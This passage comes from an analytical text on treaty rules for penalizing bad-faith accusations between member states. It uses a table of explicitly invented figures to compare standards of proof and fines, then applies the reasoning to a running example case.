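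A stricter standard of proof protects honest accusers but exposes fewer liars, so the formula requires a higher fine. The figures below are again invented.

| Standard for a finding of bad faith | Liars exposed | Honest accusers misjudged | Fine needed | Honest accuser's expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75 percent | 45 percent | 6 percent | €67 million | €4 million |
| 90 percent | 30 percent | 2 percent | €100 million | €2 million |
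| 99 percent | 10 percent | 0.5 percent | €300 million | €1.5 million |

A 90 percent standard is better than a 99 percent one. Raising it to 99 would save an honest accuser only €500,000 on average, and it would triple a fine that governments might already refuse to pay. The 90 percent standard also matches the one for expelling a host. The outside panel should make the finding, because a vote among the members would let a popular host punish an unpopular accuser.

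Careless accusations are difficult to penalize. An accuser that relied on one bad test may still have cared whether the charge was true, and a heavy fine for sloppy work would deter members without good laboratories. The treaty can instead list the steps an accuser should take before going public: repeat the test on another machine, have someone else repeat it, and ask the host for an explanation. An accuser that took all these steps should not be found careless. One that went public without taking any of them would have to explain why.

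A member that learns it made a mistake should also be able to withdraw its charge without penalty, as long as it does so promptly and as publicly as it made the charge. Governments are reluctant to admit errors even when there is no penalty, and a fine would make them more reluctant. But a member that keeps quiet about its mistake to prolong the inquiry is acting in bad faith, even if it believed the charge when it made it.

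In the running case, A's records show that its testers reported every subject they had tried and gave the laboratory their questions. Nothing in the files suggests that they doubted the result. The panel therefore rejects B's request for a penalty, and A pays nothing. A would owe €31 million under a rule that fined every failed charge. The panel was 98 percent sure that the tampering had happened, but the charge failed because it could not attribute the tampering to B.
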